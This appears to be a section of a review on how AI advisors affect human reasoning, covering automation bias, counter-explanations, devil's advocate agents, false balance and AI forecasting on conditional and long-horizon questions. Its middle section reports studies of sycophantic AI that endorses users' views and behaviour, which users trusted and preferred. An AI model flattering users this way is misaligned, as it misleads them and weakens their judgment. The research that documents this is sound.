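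People often accept a wrong AI suggestion when they would have judged correctly without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

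Explaining AI advice doesn't reliably prevent biased advice from misleading people. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate even when the system showed visual explanations. An explanation of why the system reached its answer gives a reader little reason to look for a different answer.

Showing users reasons against the AI's answer seems to work better, if they don't see them every time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested showing users a counter-explanation only when their trust in the AI was high. Over-reliance fell by 10–23%, and the accuracy of users' final decisions rose by 8–20%. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less, and in one setting it made high-trust users less accurate than showing none. The researchers suggest that users stop reading the counter-explanations closely. An advisor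 that ends every answer with reasons it may be wrong could have the same problem.

In groups, a counter-argument can also make it easier for others to disagree. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes teams in which an AI played devil's advocate. Some junior members felt less alone in dissenting, and one said it "gave a little more power to minority opinions". Senior members found it less useful over time. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people who play devil's advocate often argue half-heartedly for views they don't hold, which is one reason to give the role to an AI. The paper also cites an experiment on predicting risks in which an AI devil's advocate improved teams' decisions under some conditions.

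Policy, intelligence and finance appear to have no comparable trials. In those fields, unlike in medicine, the right answer often becomes known only years later or never, so a trial would need another way to score decisions.

### How readers respond to qualified and two-sided advice

People who value actively open-minded thinking (AOT) give credit to sources that show it. In a second study, Baron and High showed 100 adults pairs of statements, one of which was plainly overconfident. For example, one scientist says an earthquake "won't happen" and another says it "is unlikely". The more strongly people endorsed AOT, the more they favoured the cautious statement when judging how credible it was (a correlation of 0.47) and whether they would rely on the speaker (0.36). But they saw the two statements side by side, whereas a person who asks an AI advisor a question normally gets one answer, with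 nothing to compare it to.

Trusting a source that considers both sides is different from reasoning well when shown both sides. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how plausible answers to 100 common-sense questions were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was a bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. Its argument against the bedroom was that people often share bedrooms. The table averages the results from two sets of questions.

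| Arguments shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Showing both arguments lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.7 points and barely changed those of wrong answers. The gap between them shrank by about a third, so this false balance made people worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Even an argument in favour made right answers seem less likely, perhaps because people wonder why anyone would argue for something obvious.

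The arguments in the experiment contained no new evidence, only circumstances that might apply, and people need little help with common sense. A counter-argument that tells a reader about contamination at a drug factory is different because it supplies new evidence. Still, the experiment is evidence against advisors that routinely argue each side without saying which is stronger.

For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers, who found the models of the time bland and too ready to present all sides without judging between them. One called the models "cowardly". Several wanted an opponent with a position rather than a list of considerations, and said they would welcome a model that attacked their ideas.

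### Flattery, trust and willingness to reconsider

Most people seem to prefer an advisor that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. On a seven-point scale, people who used the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, an alternative that an open-minded advisor should raise.

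Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so we can't tell whether flattery made people surer of themselves or the other version made them less sure. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for the second explanation in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They compared a flattering AI with a neutral one and a challenging one that questioned users' views. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the flattering AI felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. In a separate study of conflicts, people who got flattering advice did not blame the other person more than people who got neutral advice.

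If this is right, an advisor that only stops flattering will change little, while one that raises objections can make people reconsider. But when 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the flattering one. They mainly said it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

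Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested an advisor whose prompt resembles AOT more closely. They instructed GPT-5.4 mini to judge claims on their merits, disagree respectfully where appropriate, and change its position only for new evidence or a valid reason. When a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the model ended up right 81.9% of the time with the prompt and 59.6% without it. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of the advisor, two of them flattering.

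| Outcome | Accuracy prompt | No special prompt | Strongly flattering prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after pressure (simulated users) | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Discussions in which users changed their opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions in which users lost confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

Users rated the accurate version lower for trust than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and lower for respect and satisfaction than all the others. It didn't change opinions more often. It seemed to lower confidence more often than the ordinary version, but the overall test for differences between versions narrowly missed significance after correction. On questions such as whether a four-day week should be standard, nobody can say whether less confidence was an improvement. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with the AI's feedback, and the final emails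 were about equally good with every version.

The low ratings may be a response to tone as much as to disagreement, because the prompt changed both. Doctors in the diagnosis trial did not mind criticism, and at least 96% enjoyed working with the AI. But they had volunteered for a study of AI and were solving a problem with a right answer, while users in the other experiments were defending an opinion or their own behaviour. Whatever the reason for the low ratings, a company that judges its advisor by user ratings could easily remove the behaviour that makes people reconsider.

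### Delay and indecision

A search for counter-evidence takes time, and the harm can happen before the search is finished. In the earlier example, the owner faces a 15% risk of a flood and, without a survey, buys the barriers for 10. Suppose a survey would show with equal probability that the risk is really 5% or 25%. At 5%, the owner skips the barriers and has an expected loss of 5. At 25%, the owner buys them for 10. The average is 7.5, so the survey is worth 2.5.

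The survey is worth less if a fifth of the risk falls in the weeks before the results arrive. If the risk is 25%, the owner faces a 5% chance of an unprotected flood and otherwise still pays for the barriers, for an expected cost of 14.5. If the risk is 5%, the expected loss is still 5. The average of the two is 9.75, so the survey is now worth only 0.25. An advisor that suggests more research should therefore also say what waiting will cost.

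Indecision can also lead to losses, because doing nothing usually amounts to choosing one of the options. If an advisor describes both sides of the flood question but gives no estimate, an owner who can't decide ends up without barriers and loses the same 5 as one who was told the risk was 5%. The advisor can avoid this without hiding any doubt by giving a probability and the threshold for acting. For example, it can say that the risk is probably between 10% and 20% and that the barriers are worth buying anywhere in that range.

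Better advice may take longer to use. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but needed more time. Whether the better decisions justify the extra time depends on what else the doctors could have done with it.

### Conditional and distant questions

The homeowner's decision depends on the chance of damage with barriers and the chance without them. Only one of these gets tested, since the owner either buys the barriers or doesn't. Many important decisions have this form, such as whether to pass a law meant to reduce crime. AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on ordinary short-term questions, but this result comes mostly from questions about what will happen rather than what an action would change.

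Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions. They would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

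A correct conditional forecast can also mislead a decision maker. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win the next election. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helps them win, even if their policies do no harm. An advisor has to look for such alternative explanations before treating the forecast as a reason to vote for or against them, and scoring the forecast alone wouldn't show whether the advisor had done so.

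One way to score causal forecasts is to run a simulated world with and without a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) had models forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build civilisations. The researchers can copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a country's form of government, and play both versions to the end. They present their tests of such changes as demonstrations, and a simple game with fixed rules may be a poor guide to real politics. Accuracy fell as the models forecast further ahead. On yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score for nine models worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than always answering 50%.

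Yes-or-no scores can also hide errors that would ruin a decision. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast ranges for things that grow faster and faster and may suddenly stop, such as epidemics, house prices in a bubble and hyperinflation. At long horizons, more capable models gave worse ranges because they extended the upper end along the growth curve. In the Freeciv games, capability correlated with accuracy at +0.67 for the nearest horizon and −0.42 for the furthest. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better (+0.45). A yes-or-no score on "will the figure be higher than today?" doesn't distinguish a forecast that is slightly too high from one that is a million times too high, a difference that matters to someone deciding how many hospital beds to prepare.

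Mentioning an alternative can do little to improve a forecast. In one printed response forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise them, then wrote "But following the trend..." and gave central estimates about seven million times too high. A judge looking for signs of AOT in the text would have found one. A general reminder that the trend might not continue did not fix the problem for COVID-19 or hyperinflation, though it partly helped with house prices. Telling the models that the data were COVID-19 cases in a named country did fix it for that disease, which suggests that specific knowledge helps more than a general warning.

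When an outcome is decades away, users can't wait to see how accurate the advice was, so they have to judge it by its reasons. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from the process, which makes experts and decision makers think through possible futures together. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. A user who reads only the probability an AI gives gets none of that benefit, however open-minded the reasoning behind it.
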